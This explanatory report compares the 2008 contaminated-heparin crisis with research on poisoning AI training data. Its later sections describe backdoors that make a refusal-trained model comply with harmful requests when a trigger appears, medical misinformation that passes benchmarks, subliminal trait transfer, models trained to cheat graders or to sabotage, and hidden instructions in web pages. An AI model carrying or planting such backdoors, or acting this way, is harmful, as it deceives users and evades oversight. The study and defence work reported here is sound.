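Adverse-event reports also miss harm that nobody connects with a drug. Kaiser and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in adults who had open-heart surgery at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. These patients were probably at particular risk because they receive very large doses of heparin at once.

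The researchers carried out a cohort study, which compares outcomes between people who were exposed to something and people who were not. The exposed group was 220 patients who had surgery between November 2007 and February 2008. The potential controls were 1,197 patients from the same months in the three previous winters and the two following ones. The researchers used 24 characteristics, including other illnesses and details of the operation, to estimate how likely each patient was to belong to the exposed group. They then matched each exposed patient with up to five controls with similar estimates, which left 918 controls.

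| Outcome in hospital | Possibly exposed (220 patients) | Matched controls (918 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five complications below | 46 (20.9%) | 110 (12.0%) |
| Pneumonia | 33 (15.0%) | 76 (8.3%) |
| Stroke | 9 (4.1%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| Kidney failure needing dialysis | 8 (3.6%) | 23 (2.5%) |
| Cardiac arrest | 6 (2.7%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Heart attack | 4 (1.8%) | 8 (0.9%) |
| Death | 13 (5.9%) | 32 (3.5%) |

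After further adjustment, the odds of a complication were about twice as high in the exposed group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.0. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. At the journal editor's request, an independent statistician repeated the analysis and got nearly the same result for complications. The first analysis also found longer stays in intensive care, but that difference was not statistically significant in the second.

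If the exposed patients had suffered complications at the same rate as the controls, about 26 of them would have had one. Instead, 46 did, so contaminated heparin might account for complications in some 20 more patients at a single hospital. Doctors would have reported few of these cases to the FDA as suspected heparin reactions. Pneumonia is a common complication of heart surgery, and a doctor who saw it days after an operation would have had little reason to suspect the heparin.

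The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers had no lot numbers for individual patients. They inferred exposure from the dates and from pharmacy invoices, which showed that all the multi-dose vials delivered in that period were on the recall list. That list also included uncontaminated heparin, so some patients counted as exposed probably received no OSCS, which would tend to hide a real effect.

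A more serious problem is that all the exposed patients had surgery in the same winter. Anything else unusual about those four months, such as more respiratory infections or a change in hospital practice, could have produced the same result. This is a real possibility because pneumonia accounts for most of the excess. Matching patients by their illnesses and operations cannot rule it out. The researchers also lacked complete records of blood transfusions, which affect recovery. They called their finding "hypothesis-generating" and asked for access to national surgical data to repeat the study on a larger scale.

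The study was possible only because the hospital already took part in a national register of heart surgery. Independent staff recorded the same set of complications for every patient, whether or not anyone suspected a drug.

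## Laboratory tests and plant inspections

Patients' reactions led investigators to Baxter's heparin but could not show what was wrong with it. The material had passed tests by both SPL and Baxter before it went on sale.

### Why OSCS passed the release tests

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) sets quality standards for drugs sold in the United States and the tests for checking them. The heparin standard dated from 1950. Its strength test measured how much a sample delayed clotting in plasma, the liquid part of blood. Other tests checked for stray proteins, fats and DNA, but none checked for foreign sugar molecules, according to HospiMedica's *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Bioassay Developed to Protect Heparin Supplies* (2008). Heparin and OSCS are both long chains of sugars.

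Heparin was defined by its effect on clotting because it is a mixture, and chemists had no single structure to compare a sample with. But the clotting test relied on the assumption that anything mixed into heparin would weaken it, so a contaminated sample would fail. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "fatal flaw".

OSCS also delays clotting. Heparin does so by attaching to antithrombin, a blood protein that then blocks factor Xa and thrombin, two of the enzymes needed to form a clot. OSCS has little effect on antithrombin and works mainly through another protein, heparin cofactor II. A clotting test measures the delay, whichever protein is responsible. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* (Hogwood, Naggi and colleagues, 2018) compared genuine heparin with OSCS extracted from contaminated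 heparin. The table gives the results in international units of activity per milligram.

| Test | Heparin | OSCS |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting time in sheep plasma | 226 | 181 |
| Clotting time in human plasma | 209 | 56 |
| Blocking factor Xa through antithrombin | 214 | 5.7 |
| Blocking thrombin through antithrombin | 209 | 4.9 |
| Blocking thrombin through heparin cofactor II | 241 | 187 |

The sheep-plasma test is adapted from the former European standard and is probably the closest of the five to the release test. OSCS is about 80 per cent as strong as heparin in it. If their effects are additive, a blend of 80 per cent heparin and 20 per cent OSCS would score about 217, only 4 per cent below pure heparin. A manufacturer could easily mistake that for ordinary variation in a natural product. The same blend would score about 172 in the factor Xa test, almost 20 per cent below pure heparin.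 Even switching from sheep to human plasma would have produced a fall of about 15 per cent.

A weak result would not have identified OSCS, however. Mendes, Meneghetti and colleagues (2019), in *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, found that contaminated samples delayed clotting less than pure heparin did. A technician might have concluded that the batch was just weak. The release test measured how well the product worked, not what it was made of. Benchmarks similarly measure how well an AI model performs, and a model can pass them after someone has altered its training data.

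### How chemists identified OSCS

When reports of reactions began to arrive, Baxter's usual tests of the active ingredient did not reveal the cause. *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny* (Wechsler, 2008) reports that more advanced methods then found a heparin-like substance in material from both of SPL's plants, in Wisconsin and Changzhou. The FDA lacked the instruments and expertise to identify the substance, so in February 2008 the agency contacted five outside scientists. Baxter had also called in Robert Linhardt, a heparin chemist. He told *Scientific American* that FDA officials were soon phoning him daily to suggest experiments, apparently to confirm results they already had.

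The most useful method was nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). A chemist places the sample in a strong magnetic field and exposes it to radio waves. Hydrogen atoms respond at slightly different frequencies depending on the atoms around them, so each kind of molecule produces its own pattern of peaks. On the standard scale, Mendes and colleagues list a peak at 2.04 for heparin, 2.08 for dermatan sulfate (a common impurity in heparin) and 2.16 for OSCS. Any substance that contains hydrogen adds its own peaks if there is enough of it, so the chemist can detect a contaminant without first guessing what it is.

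Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008), in *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin*, examined suspect lots with several high-resolution methods. According to *Researchers Identify Heparin Chemical Contaminant* (2008), they used NMR together with liquid chromatography, which separates a sample's components, and mass spectrometry, which weighs them. The lots contained dermatan sulfate and a chain of two alternating sugars, glucuronic acid and N-acetylgalactosamine, which form the backbone of chondroitin sulfate. Heparin contains glucosamine in place of the galactosamine.

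Natural chondroitin sulfate typically has one sulfate group for each pair of sugars. The contaminant had four, one at every available position. The researchers confirmed the identification by adding sulfate groups to ordinary chondroitin sulfate and showing that the product matched the contaminant.

The tests the FDA had by late February did not identify the contaminant. The US health department later acknowledged that the tests were imprecise and had probably classed some good lots as suspect. The FDA published screening methods on 6 March and identified the contaminant as OSCS on 17 March.

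A test for OSCS let the epidemiologists check individual lots, which CDC's comparison of clinics could not do. Nearly all the reactions with a known lot involved contaminated heparin.

OSCS still might not have been the cause. Whoever adulterated the heparin could have introduced another impurity at the same time, and OSCS might have been only a harmless sign of it, so researchers had to test OSCS on its own.

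### Experiments with plasma and pigs

Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008), in *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events*, screened suspect and control lots from the FDA without knowing which were suspect, so their expectations could not influence the results. The Hospitalist's *Researchers elucidate mechanism of heparin contaminant* reports that they screened 29 lots, including 13 linked to reactions. All 13 suspect lots contained OSCS and activated the blood-pressure pathway described below, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*.

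Heparin containing 19.3 per cent OSCS activated kallikrein when added to human plasma. Kallikrein lowers blood pressure by releasing bradykinin, which widens blood vessels. The contaminated heparin also produced C3a and C5a, protein fragments that can cause allergic-type symptoms. Uncontaminated heparin did neither at the same concentrations. These effects could plausibly explain the patients' reactions, including those in which blood pressure fell without hives or swelling.

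Unexpectedly, contaminated heparin activated kallikrein at 2.5 and 25 micrograms per millilitre but not at 250. The researchers suggest that a high concentration of heparin blocks or uses up factor XII, a blood protein that starts this activation. A laboratory that tested only the highest concentration would have missed the effect.

The researchers also made OSCS from chondroitin sulfate, and it had the same effects on plasma. This is stronger evidence than the tests on suspect lots that OSCS caused these effects, because material made in the researchers' own laboratory could not have contained an unknown impurity from a Chinese workshop.

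The FDA also wanted evidence from live animals. Sasisekharan, whose MIT group led the work, asked a colleague at Virginia Tech for help. The team there designed a pig study and got it approved within nine hours, then carried it out in two weeks, according to Virginia Tech's *Veterinary college's research team contributes to landmark heparin study*. The researchers gave each pig one of four substances and monitored the animal for an hour.

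| Substance infused | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncontaminated heparin | No reactions |
| Ordinary chondroitin sulfate | No reactions |
| Contaminated heparin | Blood pressure fell by at least 30 per cent in two of six pigs |
| OSCS made in the laboratory | Blood pressure fell sharply and heart rate rose in every pig; one had difficulty breathing |

The result for contaminated heparin is weak by itself. If the group given uncontaminated heparin also had six pigs, and the contaminant had no effect, there is about a 23 per cent chance that both reactions would occur in the pigs given contaminated heparin. The result for pure OSCS is much stronger, probably because of the dose. The pigs received equal weights of each substance, so if the contaminated heparin was again 19.3 per cent OSCS, those given pure OSCS received about five times as much OSCS. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate had no effect, which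 suggests that the extra sulfate was responsible.

*Structure Elucidation and Biological Activity of the Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Contaminant* reports a more direct test of the mechanism, in which larger doses of OSCS caused larger falls in blood pressure in pigs and rats. A drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the fall in rats. The researchers saw no effect at doses equivalent to heparin with about 3 per cent OSCS, so the least contaminated lots may have been harmless to most patients. But the FDA found no clear association between the amount of OSCS in a lot and the kind of reaction patients had. Adverse-event reports are probably too incomplete to reveal such an association if there was one.

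Some of the scientists involved had financial interests in heparin. Several of Kishimoto's co-authors worked for Momenta Pharmaceuticals or had received consulting fees from it. GAO criticised the FDA for accepting unpaid help from two scientists who consulted for firms associated with contaminated heparin. One of them had co-founded a company with a heparin product awaiting FDA approval, and about 30 of that company's staff worked on identifying the contaminant. The FDA said it had no time to address these ties during the crisis. The ties do not seem to have distorted the main finding. Ten years later Hogwood and colleagues, most of them at a British standards laboratory and a London university, also found that OSCS activates kallikrein and that heparin does not.

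### The missed inspection

The FDA had never inspected the Changzhou plant. When Baxter applied in 2004 to buy its active ingredient there, an FDA chemist asked colleagues to check the plant's record. He chose "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical", according to staff of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. He had entered the correct numbers for Baxter's application and Changzhou SPL's file, but the software did not check that they matched the name.

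The FDA had inspected the other factory in 2002, when that factory made a diuretic and an antibiotic. The official who decided against a new inspection cited that recent visit and a mistaken belief that the plant produced only crude heparin. China's drug regulator had not inspected the SPL plant either. It had classed SPL's business as a chemical manufacturer, and it did not inspect plants that made drugs for export.

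FDA inspectors finally visited the plant in February 2008, and the agency sent it a warning letter on 21 April. According to the letter, the plant could not show that its processing steps were "capable of effectively removing impurities". The plant also had no adequate system for evaluating its suppliers or the crude heparin they delivered, and had not verified that its test methods worked under actual conditions of use. Wechsler adds that inspectors saw signs the plant had used crude heparin from an unacceptable vendor.

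Baxter had audited the plant in September 2007. The company said it had found similar problems, but the House staff thought the audit's results differed significantly from the FDA's. The audit team declared the problems resolved in a letter dated 26 February 2008, within days of the FDA's visit.

The missed inspection was a serious error, but it probably did not cause the outbreak. The House staff accepted that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected OSCS in crude heparin that arrived in 2007. Such an inspection might have revealed poor control of suppliers, and correcting that could have made adulteration harder. But SPL's Wisconsin plant, which was subject to inspection every two years because it was in the United States, also produced contaminated active ingredient.

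Crosse (2011) told the Senate in *Drug Safety* that the FDA inspected about 8 per cent of all foreign plants in the 2007 financial year, a rate at which inspecting each one once would have taken 13 years. The agency did not know how many there were, and its databases disagreed, with one listing about 3,000 and another about 6,800. The FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firm in the 20 months before the crisis, while OSCS was already in the supply. Over the next 25 months it made 14 inspections at 11 Chinese heparin firms, only two of which it had inspected before.

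### The search for the source

FDA inspectors also tried to investigate suppliers further up the chain, but two consolidators refused them full access. One would not let them walk through its laboratory or see its records. The FDA nevertheless classified both visits as "no action indicated" and did not try to return.

Officials told GAO that they had concentrated on the companies these consolidators supplied, and that at least one of the two did not ship crude heparin directly to the United States. But the FDA's import data showed that both had shipped it there directly in 2006. Officials also said that refusing an inspection was not generally a legal reason to stop a company's products at the border.

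The Chinese authorities limited the search further. They refused the FDA's request to conduct a criminal investigation in China. They also sealed some companies' heparin stocks and told the companies not to break the seals. Because of this, at least one company could not work out which suppliers had sold it contaminated material. About a year later, the FDA learned that this company had finished its tests and permanently dropped two suppliers.

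Mendes and colleagues later narrowed down where the adulteration took place. They tested crude heparin from Techpool, a consolidator that was also SPL's partner in the Changzhou plant, and finished active ingredient from the plant. Of the 19 crude batches, 17 contained oversulfated contaminants, which made up 7.6 to 28.1 per cent of the material. Eight of the 12 finished batches were also contaminated, at 3.7 to 25.2 per cent. The contaminants were therefore present before final purification, which did not reliably remove them. The tests do not show whether Techpool or one of its workshops added them.

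The contaminant also varied in structure, with some batches containing fully sulfated OSCS and others a less sulfated version. This could mean that several people were making it, or that one producer's process was unreliable.

The motive was almost certainly money. Crude heparin cost $2,000 a kilogram and OSCS cost $20, so replacing a fifth of each kilogram would save about $396. The shortage of pigs raised the price of heparin and may also have made the substitution easier to hide. Wechsler reports that some people suspected at the time that pig disease had led consolidators to buy from small workshops they had not tested.

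A cheap filler such as sugar would have saved as much money, but a batch that was one-fifth sugar would have been about a fifth weaker in the clotting test. One group of researchers cited by GAO concluded that whoever chose OSCS already knew how it affected clotting. That seems likely, though a supplier could have found by trial and error which substances buyers would accept.

### Changes to the standard and the law

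*The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes how USP revised the heparin standard in three stages.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | NMR and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by their electric charge, to confirm identity and detect OSCS |
| October 2009 | Tests of factor Xa and thrombin in place of the clotting test; a form of chromatography in place of electrophoresis; tighter limits on impurities |
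| May 2014 | Limits on the size of the heparin chains; tighter limits on protein and on fragments of DNA and RNA |

The NMR test had to be practical for factories, where technicians might have little experience with the method, so USP's experts reduced it to a short list of checks. The technician looks for five groups of peaks that heparin should produce, and for any peaks in regions of the chart where it should produce none. The test can detect OSCS at 0.25 per cent of a sample, and the chromatography test can detect it at 0.1 per cent. Devlin and colleagues explain that one of the size limits is also meant to stop manufacturers from blending a failed lot into good ones.

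Baxter had recalled its vials, and monthly reports of adverse events had returned to about their earlier level by May, before the revised standard was published. The dates therefore do not support Szajek and colleagues' claim that the new tests ended the rise in adverse events. The FDA's screening methods from March may have helped, and the new tests have probably kept contaminated heparin out since then. By June 2010 the FDA had tested 141 samples of imported heparin and found OSCS in three, one of them after the crisis was over.

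Companies now also test crude heparin, and the FDA published guidance on this in 2013. Testing at this stage can reveal an adulterated delivery before a manufacturer mixes it with other material, while the supplier may still be traceable.

Under the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, drugs count as adulterated if the owner of the plant that made them refuses, delays or limits an inspection, and the FDA can keep them out of the country. The consolidators' refusals in 2008 had no such consequence. The act also requires drug companies to control their raw materials as part of their manufacturing practice. A later law requires an electronic identifier on packages of prescription drugs, which makes a recall easier but, like a lot number, cannot be used to trace a drug to a particular workshop.

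When Devlin and colleagues reviewed the heparin standard in 2019, it still relied on NMR, chromatography, limits on chain size and the two enzyme tests.

### Whether better tests would have prevented the harm

If the 2008 tests had been in use two years earlier, they would almost certainly have stopped the contaminated heparin. Samples from Changzhou contained at least 2 per cent OSCS, and according to Devlin and colleagues, even the first version of the NMR test could detect 0.5 per cent. Using NMR to monitor the purity of heparin was not new either, as Szajek and colleagues cite a 1989 paper on it.

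Nobody was looking for OSCS in 2006, because nobody had reason to think anyone would make it and sell it as heparin. A regulator cannot require a separate test for every substance a supplier might add.

This objection is convincing against tests for particular contaminants, but less so against tests of identity. A manufacturer using NMR in 2006 could have seen that a sample contained something besides heparin, even without knowing what it was. The general danger was also becoming known in 2007, when pets died after eating food made with wheat gluten that contained melamine, a cheap chemical that registers as protein in a standard test. These deaths came too late to keep OSCS out of the supply, but they could have prompted regulators to ask which drug tests were similarly easy to fool.

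Experts disagree about how well the new standard would work against a different adulterant. Szajek and colleagues do not think another contaminant could get past it. Their group includes staff of the FDA, USP and heparin companies, who helped to develop the standard or must comply with it. Devlin and colleagues are less confident, warning that screening designed mainly around OSCS may leave heparin poorly protected against other substances, and that chromatography does not easily separate molecules with similar structures. They suggest comparing each sample's full chemical profile with a library of genuine heparins.

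The standard probably protects well against another fraud of the same kind. An adulterant would have to resemble heparin in its NMR peaks, electric charge and chain length, and also block both enzymes to the right degree. A substance that did all this might cost nearly as much to make as heparin. A forger could instead add too little to detect, but replacing 0.1 per cent of a kilogram of crude heparin with something as cheap as OSCS would save only about $2.

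That reasoning does not apply to sabotage or to an accidental impurity, because a very toxic substance could do harm at levels too low for these tests to detect. Kishimoto and colleagues proposed an additional test that measures whether a sample activates kallikrein in plasma. This test could catch an unfamiliar contaminant that lowered blood pressure in the same way as OSCS, but not one that harmed patients through a different mechanism.

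## Experiments with altered training data

Heparin contaminated with OSCS passed the release tests because OSCS delays clotting, as heparin does. The AI equivalent would be a model that kept its usual benchmark scores after someone altered its training data in a harmful way. Researchers can test for this more directly than anyone could with heparin patients, by training one model on altered data and another on unaltered data, then giving both the same tests.

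### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published the experiment closest to the heparin case in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They added AI-generated misinformation on certain medical topics to the Pile, a large collection of text that developers use to train language models. Models trained on the altered text gave far more harmful answers about those topics. They also gave more harmful answers about medical topics that the researchers had not targeted, which surprised the team.

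The researchers then used vaccine misinformation to look for the smallest alteration that still had an effect. When they replaced 0.01 per cent of the training text, over 10 per cent of the models' answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. When they replaced 0.001 per cent, over 7 per cent of answers were still harmful. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as saying that this alteration increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. They had replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, and the false text cost $5 to generate.

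The 4.8 per cent increase is probably in percentage points, which would mean that the unaltered models gave harmful answers a little over 2 per cent of the time and the alteration roughly tripled that. If the increase were proportional, the unaltered rate would already have been close to 7 per cent, and the researchers would have needed to grade tens of thousands of answers to detect any difference. Either way, more than nine answers in ten were not harmful, so Tangermann's headline, which calls "the whole thing" compromised, is an exaggeration.

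The altered models performed about as well as the unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. Medical benchmarks typically consist of exam-style questions with fixed answers, so a model could probably keep its score while giving bad advice about vaccines in free-form answers.

The team also tried to repair the models after training by changing the instructions, training the models further on following instructions, and letting them look up documents while answering. Kowatek reports that none of this helped. That is discouraging for companies that build on someone else's model, because these are their main remedies.

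The researchers had more success with a screen that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical facts and the relations between them. NYU Langone gives the screen's sensitivity, the share of harmful content it caught in a simulation, as 91.9 per cent. At that rate, if 7 per cent of a model's answers were harmful, the screen would miss about six harmful answers in every 1,000 the model gave. Sensitivity also doesn't account for false alarms, so a screen that rejected every answer would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent.

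The screen is closer to an identity test for heparin than to a strength test, because it compares a model's output with a reference for what that output should be. It does not need access to the training data, so a hospital could use it on a model it bought. But it can only check claims that the database covers, and it would miss other kinds of harmful change, such as a model writing insecure code.

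According to NYU Langone's account, the researchers injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This wording is loose, because they altered a training dataset and only estimated what a similar attack on the largest version of LLaMA 2 would require. The experiment is good evidence that a benchmark can miss this kind of change, but weaker evidence about how often an attacker could get such text past a large developer's filters.

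Other medical experiments support the same conclusion. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed a finished model instead of its training data. They planted false medical facts by altering 1.1 per cent of the model's weights, and its performance on other biomedical tasks was largely unchanged. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for fine-tuning on poisoned data, which did not markedly degrade the model.

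### A small number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the huge quantity of ordinary text in a training set would dilute anything harmful. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase.

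The team trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers). The larger models received proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

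The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. If this holds for larger models, collecting more text gives a developer no extra protection, while attackers gain more places to put the documents.

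Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach a model. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a developer's training set, not writing enough of them.

To measure the effect on benchmarks, the researchers used a different model, with 6.9 billion parameters and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks, it scored within one percentage point of the same model without the backdoor. This is less surprising than the medical result, because no benchmark question contained the trigger for the switch.

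A third experiment involved behaviour that could do real harm. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. They gave one version 1,000 ordinary examples and another 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned version complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them all when it was absent. The table shows the models' scores on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks.

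| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easier questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| School science, harder questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered all the scores, partly because the models got worse at answering in the required format. But the poisoned version beat the clean one on every benchmark, so a company choosing between them on these scores would have picked the one with the backdoor. The researchers suspect the poisoned version scored higher because its training examples were more varied.

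Backdoors can also fade, as the German one slowly did when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. They then imitated safety training by giving the models German questions with English answers, which almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent.

This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who has not noticed a backdoor lacks that knowledge, much as a heparin manufacturer in 2006 had no reason to test for OSCS. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors planted during fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models. But nobody has settled whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training would survive a commercial model's full training process.

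### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

In the experiments described so far, someone reading the altered data could in principle have recognised the false claims or the gibberish. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that readers cannot always recognise such changes. They studied cases where one model, the teacher, writes training data for another, the student. Developers often train models this way because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples.

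*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. The lists did not mention cats. A student model trained only on these lists sometimes acquired the obsession, and would answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a smaller model with public weights.

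The effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. The number lists presumably contain faint statistical traces of the teacher's weights, which only a near-identical model would pick up. A company that knows where its models and data came from could therefore work out where it is exposed, and an inventory of components would help if it recorded which model generated each dataset.

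*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. A later paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), partly supports this view. It found that a trait could pass to a student when the whole model was trained, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so its customers cannot tell whether it uses LoRA or trains the whole model.

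Some attacks of this type may work even when the models don't share a base model. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a related effect that transferred between different models. The effect depended on the proportion of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples, so the figure of 250 documents is unlikely to be a general rule.

A filter for objectionable content would do little against number lists. Other kinds of data pose the same problem. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

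### Clean data that strengthens the effect

Clarke and colleagues tested the assumption that clean data can only weaken poisoned data. They again used number lists, from a teacher instructed to answer in German. Every request in the poisoned data came from a user with a particular name. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists from the same model without the German instruction, the student answered 72 per cent of questions in German if the user gave that name, and kept to English if the user gave another name.

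They found the same pattern in other settings. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other handwritten digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

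Adding data also means training for longer, but that does not explain the German result. The researchers trained a student on the poisoned lists alone for just as long, and it still never answered in German.

Their explanation resembles the logic of a case-control study. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the unwanted behaviour. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, which is more prominent, so the behaviour does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, which makes the trigger the more likely explanation. The unaffected dialysis clinics in CDC's investigation served the same purpose.

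Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning that found the opposite. In that study, the trait nearly vanished once a quarter of the data came from an unaffected teacher. The trigger probably accounts for the difference, because when Clarke and colleagues removed it from their own data, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Unrelated clean data had much less effect than clean data resembling the poison, and usually had none.

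The third row of the table is the most relevant to safety. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on simple tasks under an instruction to do whatever would satisfy the grader. Some developers include such instructions on purpose, so that a model will connect cheating with being told to cheat and behave well otherwise. The method worked under an ordinary instruction, where the mixed-data model gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time, close to the rate for the untrained model. Under the special instruction, the rate was over three times as high, which a test using only the ordinary instruction would have missed.

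Mixing contaminated heparin with clean heparin only diluted the OSCS, and manufacturers can test each delivery before mixing it. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the same precaution could fail for training data, because a batch can appear harmless when a developer tests it alone but become harmful when combined with the rest. The developer would also need to test the model trained on the full mixture.

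It is not clear how much this matters in practice. The language models were small, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. They did not test the first round of training, or full fine-tuning of larger models. They also found that the AI model they used to recognise 19th-century answers was too lenient, so the figures in the second row of the table may be too high. This problem does not affect the German and handwriting results.

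### Checks other than benchmarks

Besides running benchmarks, some developers audit a model before releasing it, using people and automated tools to question it at length and look for signs of bad behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods on models that the company had trained to sabotage it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two benign models as a saboteur.

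Five models is a small sample, and these saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. A model with a backdoor would be harder to catch, since it behaves normally unless the auditor supplies the trigger. The vaccine misinformation should be easier to find because it appeared in answers to ordinary questions, but the auditors would have to think to ask about vaccines and check enough answers to notice a rate of 7 per cent.

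The federal patient-safety agency, AHRQ, summarised the *Nature Medicine* experiment for clinicians in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites the experiment as a reason not to use benchmark performance alone as the main safety signal. It recommends that hospitals also check outputs against medical databases and monitor how often a model produces made-up information.

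The same article argues that tools that look up documents or act on a user's behalf often face a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the tool will read while working. This leaves the model unchanged, so an audit before release might find nothing wrong with it.

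## Measuring undisclosed changes in hosted models

Researchers who train their own models can compare an altered model with an unaltered one, but a company that uses a hosted model through an API sees only the model's answers. It can still compare current answers with earlier ones, and recent methods make this cheap enough to do every hour.

### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A probability of 0.61, for example, has a log probability of about −0.5, and less likely tokens have lower values. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to detect changes to a model. Further training, or storing a model at lower precision, usually alters most of its weights slightly,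 so the log probabilities should shift even for a prompt unrelated to the change. The method uses the single letter "x" as its prompt and requests one token in reply.

The numbers also vary when nobody has changed the model, because the provider's computers process each request alongside other customers' requests, and may send the next one to a different machine. A single reading before and after a suspected change therefore proves little. The method instead compares averages:

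1. Send the prompt several times in each of two periods and record the log probabilities of the possible first tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a reply does not list a token, use the lowest value that it does list, since the missing one cannot be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.

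If there are n tokens, with averages a₁ to aₙ in the first period and b₁ to bₙ in the second, the result is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each period.

| First token | June readings | June average | July readings | July average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.60 |
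| "The" | −1.46, −1.50, −1.50, −1.54 | −1.50 | −1.26, −1.30, −1.30, −1.34 | −1.30 |

The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so S is 0.15. A permutation test shows whether ordinary variation could produce a value this large. If the model did not change, it makes no difference which replies came from June and which from July, so the tester can recalculate S for each of the 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four. Only the true division and the same division with the months swapped give a value as high as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With more replies, there are too many divisions to try, so the tester uses a random sample of them.

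Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made each version by training a model further, removing weights or adding random noise. They also tested two rival methods. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compares the text of many answers. The other method repeats 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark and compares the scores. In the table, accuracy is the probability that a changed model looks more different from the original than an unchanged one does, so guessing would score 0.5.

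| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeated algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

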